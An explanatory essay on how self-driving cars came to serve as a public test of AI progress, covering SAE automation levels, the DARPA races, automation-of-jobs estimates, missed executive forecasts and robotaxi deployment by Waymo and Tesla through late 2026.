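# Why self-driving cars became the public test of AI progress around 2018

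## What was a self-driving car in 2018, and what is a bellwether?

A self-driving car is a car that a computer steers through traffic. Around 2018, many journalists, investors and researchers treated such cars as a gauge of artificial intelligence (AI) in general, and of deep learning in particular, the technique behind most of the field's recent successes. Executives had said that cars would drive themselves by about 2018, and some very rich companies had put good engineers and plenty of deep learning on the problem. When robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) still had not arrived, the reasoning was roughly that deep learning must be stalling if it could not master a skill that nearly any adult can learn. The computer-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski made nearly this argument in *AI winter is well on its way* (2018), writing that the story of an AI revolution was starting to crack and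 that "the place where the cracks are most visible is autonomous driving".

People used "self-driving car" to mean different machines, so they also meant different things when they called the cars late. And lateness on one task is evidence about other tasks only if the tasks are connected in the right way.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The edition in force in 2018, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), starts from the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, accelerating, braking, watching for objects and events, and responding to them. This excludes deciding where and when to go.

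For the 2018 debate, the main difference between the levels is who must watch the road. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives this rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the person behind the wheel has to spot the stalled truck and step in. At Level 3, the system watches the road, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system watches the road and, if something breaks, must also bring the car to safety without help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder with the hazard lights flashing, so anyone aboard is a passenger. A Level 4 system does this only within set places and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain: one district of a city, say, or daylight and speeds under 25 miles per hour. A Level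 5 car could go wherever and whenever a human driver could manage, which includes an unfamiliar town but not a white-out snowstorm.

SAE International rejects the idea that each level is harder to reach than the one below. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because almost nothing unexpected can get in their way, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Readers therefore learn very little from the news that a company has "reached Level 4" unless they also know where, at what speed and in what weather its system can drive.

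The level also describes what the manufacturer intends to build, which may be well beyond what the car can do today. A test car with a safety driver who watches the road throughout and takes the wheel when necessary still counts as Level 4 if its makers intend the finished product to be Level 4. This rule is sensible for classifying designs, but it could mislead an outsider in 2018 who wanted to know how far the technology had come.

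### From the family car to the taxi

The public mostly talked about "self-driving cars", while engineers used the levels. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people used it for a car with no driver present, a car whose occupant is not doing the driving, and a car in which a computer does any part of the driving, which would include one with adaptive cruise control.

Still, the phrase called up a fairly definite picture of a car that a family would own. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had run a research group at MIT, wrote on his blog around January 2017 that he expected individual consumers to buy and use these cars. He foresaw problems with how owners would use them. He imagined leaving his own car to circle the block while he shipped a parcel, and parents sending empty cars ahead to hold a place in the school pick-up line. In mid-2018, Oxford Robotics Institute's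 *Self driving cars how close are we really* (2018) acknowledged that companies might never have promised autonomous cars on a large scale, but said they had made it sound as if the cars were "coming towards everyone's driveway".

Self-driving cars arrived as a taxi service. Brooks (2026) observes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, his yearly review of his own forecasts, that "self-driving car" now refers to services that feel like Uber or Lyft without the driver. A company owns the cars and runs them inside an area it has chosen and mapped. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company and leads the field in the United States, was operating in five American cities and their surroundings at the end of 2025. In California alone, it was providing over a million passenger trips a month as of September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for legislators,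 *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). As of January 2026, according to Brooks, nobody claimed to have Level 5.

Companies were considering self-driving taxis before the self-driving family car had failed. In that early post, Brooks already expected Level 4 ride-hailing in limited parts of big cities. But Level 4 sounded more ambitious then. The list of levels he copied from Wikipedia described a Level 4 system as coping with "all but a few environments such as severe weather", which suggests a car that goes nearly anywhere. Under the SAE standard, a delivery van that never leaves one business district also qualifies. An executive who promised Level 4 and a listener who believed it could therefore have had very different vehicles in mind. In 2026, people could hail a self-driving taxi in San Francisco but were still waiting for a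 self-driving car of their own.

### When a person steps in

Much of the evidence about how well the cars drove came from counting how often humans had to help. In a disengagement, a test car's automated driving switches off and a human takes over. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies testing in the state to report each year how many miles they had driven and any disengagements that occurred because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take the controls. Twenty companies had to file for 2017. Automotive Testing Technology International quotes the campaign group Consumer Watchdog as saying that such reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

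People did use California's disengagement reports to judge self-driving cars. The full text of Piekniewski's essay, which ran in VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018), cites the fact that cars with Nvidia's system could not go ten miles without a disengagement. But the reports were an incomplete measure, because a nervous safety driver or a harder route produces more disengagements. The California State Assembly paper adds that companies had to report only on cars under a testing permit, so the numbers stopped just when a company moved those cars into commercial service. California abolished the reports in April 2026. Companies now report, among other things, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and have to be retrieved or driven away by a human.

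A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so when it asks for guidance, a person helps from a distance. This is called remote assistance. The 2018 edition of SAE International's *J3016* had no entry for the term, but the 2021 edition has one and gives an example. A car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the car to go ahead. The car still does all the driving. If the distant person steers or brakes in real time, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

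Brooks thinks that remote assistance disqualifies a service from Level 4. He is wrong on the standard's own terms, since the car in the empty-bag example is a Level 4 car. His complaint is stronger if it is about evidence. Companies do not publish how often their cars request help, so someone watching the cars cannot tell how much of their competence is human. Brooks reports a belief that the requests come every few miles, but this is hearsay. The human role became partly visible in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights over much of the city. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked intersections.

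This also affects how forecasts are scored. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points would run in a major American city before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo had something that looked and felt like one, but added that, with humans in the loop, it was not what everyone had been expecting. Whether robotaxis came late or early depends partly on whether one accepts that qualification.

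### Deep learning and AI winters

Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks trained on large amounts of data. A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes an output to the next layer. The network learns its weights from examples. Engineers feed in an example, such as a photograph of a bicycle, and compare the network's output with the right answer. A training procedure then works backwards through the layers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network can label photographs that were not in the training set. The techniques are decades old, but Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, dates their revival to 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published their network's results on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition.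 Their network had about 60 million weights, and the approach soon beat most rival methods in computer vision. A self-driving car has to tell a cyclist from a mailbox, so people expected the breakthrough to help with driving too, although recognising objects is only one part of a driving system.

An AI winter is a period in which disappointment with AI leads to a collapse of funding and interest. The term first came up in a public debate at an AI conference in 1984, according to a Wikipedia entry quoted by Peters (2018) in *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another ‘AI winter’*. Another winter soon followed in the late 1980s, when personal computers destroyed the market for the expensive machines that ran most AI programs of the day and funding retreated, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. In 2018, Popular Science's *Another AI winter could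 usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* linked forecasts of a new winter to self-driving cars. Those forecasts were partly about investors, since research can keep improving during a winter or slow down outside one.

### What one task can reveal about others

A bellwether is the sheep with a bell around its neck that leads the flock. In AI, a bellwether, or indicator task, is a task where people treat progress as a sign of progress in AI as a whole. Calling driving an indicator task describes how people used it. Whether they were right to use it that way depends on how they thought driving was connected to the rest of AI, and it is easy to confuse different kinds of connection.

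Driverless taxis are a milestone, meaning an achievement worth reaching in itself. They would be useful to people who cannot drive even if no other branch of AI made any further progress. Missing a milestone is bad for the people who wanted it, but it may not be evidence about progress in fields such as machine translation or medical imaging.

A leading indicator changes before whatever it is used to predict. In hindsight, image recognition was one. Within a few years of the 2012 networks that did well on photographs, similar networks were in use in many other fields, and Brooks notes that today's language models are built on the same sort of network with many more layers. If driving were a leading indicator, delays in self-driving cars would predict delays in other fields. But driving might just as well be a lagging indicator, held back because mistakes on the road kill people, in which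 case other fields could advance quickly while the cars were still in testing.

Inferring from late robotaxis that deep learning is stalling also requires driving to be a representative task, meaning one on which progress moves with progress on the wider set of tasks one cares about. Such a task need not come first or be valuable in itself. A dull laboratory test would qualify if its scores rose and flattened along with those on the other tasks. Nobody can establish that driving is representative by studying cars alone, because that requires comparing them with measurements of the other tasks.

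In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a well-known post from May 2019, Brooks argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level abilities across the board, would have to be able to drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars are possible. The logic is sound even if driving is unrepresentative of other tasks. But it applies only to a system that can do everything, and has no bearing on how fast deep learning will improve at any other single task.

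The date Brooks used in the argument is less well supported. He took it from Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving project, who had said that driverless cars would join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. A reader replied with another interview, in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years and a phase-in over the following 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the 30 to 50 years referred to Level 5. Urmson's forecast reads more naturally as an estimate of how long it would take to replace the world's cars, and a machine could be able to drive long before that was finished.

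Finally, a task can be salient, meaning that people notice it and remember it easily. Salience depends on the audience, so a salient task need not be a milestone, a leading indicator or representative of other tasks. Videos of dancing humanoid robots, for example, are hard to forget, but Brooks does not count the dancing as practical work, because the robot repeats the same moves each time in a setting where nothing changes. A viewer learns very little from the dancing about whether the robot could load a dishwasher.

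## How did driving first come to mark the limit of what computers could do?

In the early 2000s, years before any company promised a robotaxi, economists who study automation used driving as their example of work that computers could not take over. After Google showed its self-driving cars, driving became evidence that computers were improving faster than informed people had expected.

### The left turn

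Two economists, Frank Levy of MIT and Richard Murnane of Harvard, made driving a famous example of what computers could not do. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they asked which tasks people do better than computers. They began with a mistaken prediction from 1964, when a committee of eminent scientists and economists warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. The committee had assumed that computers would soon process information in all the ways people do. This seemed plausible because a computer could already play good chess, but forty years later nobody had managed to program one to cross a crowded room and pick an apple out of a bowl, which a four-year-old can do.

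The two economists therefore arranged tasks by how well anyone can state the rules for doing them. Arithmetic was at one end, and approving a mortgage was near it, because a credit score predicts fairly well who will repay and a lender can turn that into a rule. At the other end were pattern recognition tasks, where people respond to what they see without being able to say how. Their example was a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that a programmer could supply a video camera and other sensors, but "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does.

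The argument that computers could not drive rests on two claims. The first is that nobody can spell out how to drive, which was already an old idea. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, recounts that the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi used driving as an example, because no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar replaces the skill. The second claim is that a computer can do only what a programmer has spelled out. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, built an influential model of the job market on roughly this idea, with computers replacing workers wherever the work follows explicit rules. They named driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as two everyday tasks that did not follow such rules.

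Levy and Murnane were more careful than their later reputation suggests. In a longer extract from their book, quoted by the newspaper columnist John Naughton in *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they say that putting a driver's knowledge into software is enormously difficult "at present", except in highly structured situations. That was a roughly accurate description of programming in 2004. Elsewhere in the book, they expect the boundary between human and computer work to shift as computer scientists extend what computers can do.

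### Three races and ten road trips

In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, with a $1 million prize. The course was about 140 miles long, and no vehicle finished. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled a little over seven miles. Popular Science headlined its account "DARPA's Debacle in the Desert".

DARPA held a second race in October 2005, on a 132-mile desert course, and this time five vehicles finished. A Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won in just under seven hours. This was a large improvement in a year and a half, but neither course had traffic, so the races didn't test maneuvers such as turning left across oncoming cars.

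In the third contest, in November 2007, eleven driverless vehicles had to cover about 60 miles of streets on a disused air base in California, obeying traffic law among one another and cars with human drivers. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. In the qualifying rounds, the vehicles had to turn across a stream of moving cars and judge the gaps for themselves. About three years after the book came out, machines were making more or less the turn chosen in the book. Conditions were easier than on ordinary streets, though, because DARPA had given the teams a digital map of the roads, professionals drove the other cars, and there were no pedestrians or traffic lights.

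Google hired Thrun and several other veterans of the races, and in October 2010 it disclosed that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. The cars had by then covered some 140,000 miles, always with a person at the wheel. Google's founders had set the team targets, according to a New Yorker article that Naughton quotes. One was to drive 100,000 miles on public roads. Another was to complete ten 100-mile routes, including the switchbacks of Lombard Street in San Francisco, without the driver once taking the wheel or touching the brakes. The team needed a year and a half for the ten routes. It could retry a route after failing, so success meant completing each route once.

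### How a failed example became evidence

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT compared the 2004 book with the 2010 announcement. They thought the comparison illustrated well how far technology had "taken us by surprise". Careful researchers had placed driving well beyond the reach of computers, and six years later computers were doing it. If the experts were that wrong about driving, people should also worry about other work that looked safe.

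Later accounts dropped Levy and Murnane's hedges. The two had found the rules of driving hard to imagine and the software enormously difficult at present. Brynjolfsson and McAfee summarized them as asserting that driving in traffic "is not automatable", and wrote in their next book, *The Second Machine Age*, that Levy and Murnane had concluded driving would remain a human task for the foreseeable future. Brynjolfsson and McAfee called the 2004 book by far the best work on its topic when it came out, but a flat claim of impossibility is more dramatic to refute than a cautious one.

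Anyone who had watched five vehicles cross the desert in 2005 would have found Google's announcement impressive but hardly a shock. The comparison measures how far technology had exceeded the expectations of economists, not those of roboticists. Naughton came close to making this point. He too would have said ten years earlier that computers could not drive safely in a crowded city, and he had begun to suspect that this merely reflected his ignorance of robotics. He was reassured to learn that Levy and Murnane had thought the same, though he probably shouldn't have been, since they were not roboticists either.

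Naughton did not expect autonomous vehicles on the roads any time soon, but he still thought Google's car was significant because it showed "an urgent need to revise our assumptions" about what machines can and cannot do. He was treating driving almost purely as an indicator task.

### From an example to a count of jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist, both at Oxford, next used the example in a calculation. Their paper, *The Future of Employment* (2013), opens with the left turn and the Priuses and concludes that the old boundary no longer held. They argue that, given enough data for pattern recognition, computers could already do almost any task unless it required difficult perception and handling of objects, creativity, or social intelligence. They expected software to take over truck driving and legal writing soon, but not persuasion.

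To put numbers on this, Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these labels, using nine features of each job from a US Labor Department database, then used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations in their data could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of American employment. This is the source of the famous claim that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they were estimating only what the technology might be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear, and had left out wages, regulation and public acceptance.

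Their scores for driving jobs are weaker evidence than they look. The group had hand-labeled taxi drivers as automatable, so the model's score of 0.89 for them largely repeats the group's own opinion. Heavy-truck drivers, whom the group had not labeled, scored 0.79. But the model's nine features are things like finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. None of them measures the ability to judge the speed of an oncoming car, the problem that made driving look impossible for computers in 2004. Truck drivers scored high because their work demands little creativity or persuasion. Ambulance drivers, who face the same left turns, scored only 0.25, presumably because they also look after patients.

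In a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, Oxford later credited the paper with having "rekindled a worldwide debate about automation". Until then, people discussing self-driving cars had said little about driving jobs. In December 2013 the historian Lee Vinsel complained in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Labor Question* that writers treated the cars as a luxury gadget and worried only about safety, even though hundreds of thousands of Americans, if not millions, drove for a living.

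Three years later, in December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which includes a case study of automated vehicles by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. The council estimated that the technology might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs, out of about 3.7 million that mainly involve driving. For each of six groups of drivers, it judged what share of jobs was exposed, based on job descriptions and on existing and planned technologies. The table lists these shares beside the probabilities from Oxford.

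| Drivers | Jobs, May 2015 | Probability of automation (Frey and Osborne) | Share of jobs exposed (Executive Office of the President) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1,678,280 | 0.79 | 80–100% |
| Light trucks and deliveries | 826,510 | 0.69 | 20–60% |
| School buses | 505,560 | 0.89 | 30–40% |
| Self-employed, with ride-sharing services | 364,000 | none given | 90–100% |
| Taxis and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.89 | 60–100% |
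| City and intercity buses | 168,620 | 0.67 | 60–100% |

The columns measure different things, but the gap for school buses is instructive. The council reasoned that a school-bus driver also looks after the children, and that someone would still have to do that. Counting tasks instead of whole occupations also lowers the estimates for other work. The White House report compares the Oxford figure of 47 percent with a figure of 9 percent from researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who counted tasks.

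Heavy trucks account for more than half of the council's total at either end of the range, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that truckers do little besides drive. Karen Levy, who studies the trucking industry, disputes that assumption in *RoboTruckers*. Truckers inspect the vehicle twice a day, keep the load secure and food at the right temperature, make repairs, deal with customers and paperwork, and sometimes load and unload. She expects some of this work to be automated eventually, but much later than highway driving.

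The council had not counted any new jobs that the technology might create, and it had warned that the changes "may take years or decades". Not everyone who cited the report kept these caveats. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research for reporters, told its readers that self-driving vehicles "will" replace 2 to 3 million American drivers over the next 15 years, and named the White House report as its source. The case study gives no such deadline, and its phrase "threatened or substantially altered" is much weaker than "replaced".

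### How much one counterexample can prove

Self-driving cars refuted the claim that computers can do only what a programmer has spelled out. One clear counterexample was enough because the claim was so general. Levy and Murnane may well have been right that nobody can write down the rules for a left turn, but engineers turned out not to need the full set. Software could learn some of what it needed from examples, and sensors and maps could supply more.

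It takes more evidence to show that driving stands for other tasks. Frey and Osborne point out that computers had also learned to read handwriting, the other example from 2003. Economists had picked both tasks because they seemed hard for the same reason. Part of the solution for driving was also specific to roads. Frey and Osborne give much of the credit to detailed three-dimensional maps, which a car can carry on board and which make navigation much simpler. A street mapped in this detail is already partway to the structured situation for which the 2004 argument made an exception. Engineers can't do the same for a stranger's kitchen, because the chairs and dishes move every day.

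In 2016, the Executive Office of the President noted a case where progress on driving was a poor guide to progress even on a task that seemed similar. It judged house-cleaning robots to be farther off than self-driving cars, even though both seem to need much the same abilities to find their way through complicated, changing surroundings. It pointed out that "clean the house" is vaguer than an instruction to reach a given address while following set rules.

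A successful demonstration was still far from a product. The New Yorker article that Naughton quotes reported that Google's cars had gone more than half a million miles without causing an accident, about twice as far as the average American drives between crashes. But a person had always been there to take over in difficult situations. Thrun said that on its own, the car could go only about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, a risk he thought no one would accept. Rain also caused problems, because the lasers bounced off shiny surfaces.

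In October 2016, when executives were already predicting when driverless cars would arrive, an autonomous truck hauled 50,000 cans of Budweiser 120 miles across Colorado. Karen Levy notes that the truck had a safety driver on board and an escort of four state patrol cars, three company vehicles and two tow trucks.

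## What did executives promise for 2018 to 2021, and what came of it?

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that one of the company's cars would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the wheel. Executives at several other companies also named target years for self-driving cars, mostly between 2018 and 2021. From 2018 on, anyone could compare these predictions with what had happened and judge whether AI seemed to be on schedule.

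### Eight promises

The table lists eight of these promises, roughly in the order executives made them. Five come from *The Self-Driving Car Timeline*, a survey of eleven carmakers by the research firm Emerj. These are the promises from Renault-Nissan, BMW, GM and Ford, and Tesla's promise of a coast-to-coast drive. The promise of a million robotaxis comes from Brooks (2020), an earlier edition of his yearly review. Musk gave his 2015 estimate in an interview with Fortune magazine, and John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, gave his in an online essay.

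| Speaker | Made | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Missed; Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
| Carlos Ghosn, Renault-Nissan | About 2016 | An autonomous car for city streets | 2020 | Missed |
| BMW | 2016 | "Highly and fully automated driving" in series production | 2021 | By 2019, BMW and Daimler were aiming for Level 4 in 2024 |
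| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Missed; Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York with nobody touching the wheel | End of 2017 | No such drive by the deadline |
| GM and Cruise | 2017 | A driverless taxi service | 2019 | Cruise postponed it, later carried passengers in San Francisco, and closed in 2024 |
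| Mark Fields, Ford | 2017 | A Level 4 car with no steering wheel or gas pedal, for a set area | 2021 | Missed; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None in 2020; about 1,300 in December 2026 |

These executives were promising different degrees of automation. Ghosn's 2020 city car would still have had a driver, since he didn't expect "the driverless car" until around 2025. BMW's head of autonomous driving thought that by 2021 the company should have Level 3, which needs a person ready to take over, and said Level 4 or 5 was possible. Ford's car would have driven with nobody at the controls, but only inside an area Ford had chosen. Most executives who talked about self-driving in these years meant Level 3 or Level 4, according to Emerj, and they often left out the levels because the numbers mean little to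 people outside the industry.

Some people in the industry were more careful. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said of Level 5 that "we are not even close". In 2016 he thought it very likely that a number of companies would have Level 4 cars running in specific areas within a decade, and he was right.

### What a date was good for

The companies were spending heavily. GM bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, for $581 million in 2016 and paid $500 million for about 9 percent of Lyft. Ford put $1 billion into another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017. Toyota committed $1 billion over five years to robotics and AI research, Volvo entered a $300 million joint venture with Uber, and Hyundai put $1.7 billion into its own program. By Emerj's figures, these six commitments total about $5.1 billion, excluding Google, Tesla and venture capital investment in start-ups. Shareholders presumably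 wanted to know when the revenue would start. A company that gave no date would have had trouble explaining the expense, particularly while its rivals were giving one.

Volvo and Tesla also wanted to sell self-driving features to drivers. Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, hoped to have a car that could drive itself on highways by 2021, and imagined the feature as an enticing option on premium models, at first for $10,000. Tesla sold its software before the feature existed, and Brooks recalls that many buyers paid because they expected their cars to operate as taxis soon. The promised date helped sell the software, because few customers would pay in advance for something with no date at all.

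Promised launch dates probably also helped companies hire, though the evidence for this is weaker. Few engineers had built a driverless car, and companies were taking them from one another. Argo's founders, for example, had worked at Google and Uber. An engineer choosing between employers might well have preferred the one that expected to have cars on the road in four years.

The executives weren't necessarily lying. Emerj thinks they had probably got caught up in the hype around AI, and a company is unlikely to spend $581 million on a promise it doesn't believe. But an executive who was privately unsure had several reasons to name an early year and hardly any to name a late one. Executives also didn't always have to answer for the year they named. Ford had a different chief executive by early 2019, two years before Fields's car was due.

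### How the dates slipped

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, led the field but was still far from what other companies had promised. In December 2018 it launched a taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with safety drivers still on board, for a few hundred people it had already approved as test riders.

During 2019 Waymo began sending out cars with no driver in Chandler, a suburb of about 250,000 people. Brooks reports that by the end of the year the service had 1,500 monthly users and had given about 100,000 rides. But a person monitored every ride remotely, the cars didn't run in the rain, and Waymo barred riders from talking about anything that went wrong. Brooks called the service a big step forward but would not count it as a driverless taxi service.

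Carmakers scaled back their promises the same year. Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, said the company's driverless service in San Francisco would be delayed beyond the end of 2019 because it needed many more test miles. He said the Silicon Valley motto about moving fast and breaking things "certainly doesn't cut it" for systems on which lives depend. In November, Daimler's chief executive announced a "reality check" on self-driving cars. Five years earlier, the company's chairman had said that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025.

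Ford's retreat is the one people quote most. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," its new chief executive, Jim Hackett, said in early 2019. He still expected to launch in 2021, but said that the uses would be narrow and "geo-fenced", or confined to a fixed area, because the problem was so complex. This was a smaller concession than it sounds, because Fields's promise in 2017 had also been for a predefined area. Hackett was presenting as a sober lesson a condition that hardly anyone had paid attention to in 2017. Less than a week later, Ford told investors that it planned to have 100 autonomous vehicles on the road by the end of the year.

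Musk, by contrast, said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 and that they would cost riders much less than Uber or Lyft. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter that they would eat every such Tesla on the road at the end of 2020. Tesla had none on the road by then. It began carrying taxi passengers in June 2025, with ten or twelve cars and a human supervisor in each.

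By then several of the other companies had given up. Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Argo closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying for it. Cruise got much further. Brooks credits it with the first regular service of this kind in the downtown of a major American city, San Francisco. In late 2023 another car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. GM suspended the service and disbanded the company in December 2024.

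### Eighteen misses out of eighteen

In March 2017 Brooks saved a web page of predictions about driverless cars, mostly by executives, and put twenty of them on a slide. He has updated the slide ever since. In January 2026 he reported that eighteen of the twenty had passed their deadlines, some seven years earlier. None had come true on time, and by his reading none had come true since.

Brooks chose the list before anyone knew the results and left out only a couple of predictions that did not fit on the slide, so he can't have picked the failures in hindsight. The record of zero out of eighteen shows that the executives were very poor forecasters. Its implications for the technology are less clear, because Brooks doesn't count a taxi as driverless if it sometimes needs help from a person. If he did, some of the eighteen would probably move from "never happened" to "happened late".

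Whether a promise was kept also depends on whether another company can fulfill it. Ford never ran the car that Fields described, which was to have no steering wheel or gas pedal, drive passengers around a predefined area, and never ask them to take over. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox now operates a car in Las Vegas that fits that description fairly well, though it arrived four or five years later than Ford promised. For judging AI, Zoox's car matters more than Ford's failure, because a company can drop out for reasons of its own.

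Other forecasts were so vague that they could hardly fail, so few people would have been impressed when they came true. Fiat Chrysler's Sergio Marchionne suspected that self-driving cars could be on the road by 2021. By 2019 Waymo was driving people around Chandler in Chrysler minivans, so his forecast could be counted as correct two years early.

### Brooks marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own forecasts, with dates, to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance. He promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year.

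His predictions for the earlier dates held up. He predicted that even a limited driverless taxi service, with fixed pick-up points and restrictions on weather and hours, would not run in a major American city before 2021. (His 2020 copy of the table says 2022, but he was right either way unless the suburbs of Phoenix count as a major city.) He expected services in ten major cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo was in five at the end of that year. He expected reserved freeway lanes where driverless cars talk to one another no earlier than 2024, and in January 2024 he found no plans for them anywhere.

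Forecasts that something won't happen before a given year are fairly easy to get right, though. They are equally correct whether the invention comes a year after that date or never. Brooks is doing worse where he also gave a latest year. He expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this prediction is in grave danger.

He also seems to have been wrong in the forecast that matters most here, that driverless taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not arrive before 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco appears to have offered this eight years before that date. He marks the result as "hemming and hawing", his category for things that seem to have happened but aren't quite what everyone expected. Besides the remote help, he objects that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

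This defence became harder to keep up in the summer of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks decided early that he had also been right to expect driverless taxis in fifty of the hundred biggest American cities no earlier than 2028. To be generous, he agreed to count services with remote operators, since the world "has changed out from under me". If those services count for the fifty cities, they should count for the 2032 forecast too. He is right about both forecasts under his strict rule, but under the relaxed one he is probably right about the fifty cities and wrong about 2032 by at least seven years.

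Even his prediction about fifty cities looks a little less safe than he thought. He expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, which meant it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach fifty. But Waymo was already in fourteen by early September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It would now have to grow a bit more than threefold, which is still a lot for one year.

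By a loose standard, driverless taxis first worked in a big city in about 2024. The executives' dates were several years too early; GM, for example, had said 2019. Brooks, the best-known sceptic, had said 2032 at the earliest, which was several years too late. Pratt, who had said only that it was very likely by 2026, did better than either the executives or Brooks.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo has at least 3,800 cars. More than 1,200 of them are in the San Francisco area, where they cover over 330 square miles. The service areas in Houston, Dallas and Denver were only 50 or 60 square miles in September. At the end of October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported additions to Waymo's coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area, all within a week.

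California offers the best view of how much people use Waymo because the state's utilities regulator collects ride counts. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026. That is about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year before. Waymo now gives about as many rides in California in two days as it had given in Chandler by the end of 2019.

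Growth has been uneven. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July, and the third quarter as a whole was 3 percent below the second. Its cars drove 47.9 percent of their California miles that quarter without a rider.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how many rides it gives nationally each month. Herger estimates around four million, but this is probably too high. He starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, nearly as many as Waymo gave in all of California in its record month. If Waymo's cars were as busy everywhere as they are in California, the national total would be closer to 2.8 million.

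Tesla has moved faster than its critics expected. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that only Waymo and Zoox mattered. As late as August, Bonk (2026) reported only that Tesla's cars in Austin seemed to be running without supervisors, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. By mid-November Tesla had overtaken Waymo in Texas, with 1,507 registered driverless cars to Waymo's 1,321, according to a Chinese news report on the state's records, 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers yet, but Tesla's cars in Dallas had started running around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat.

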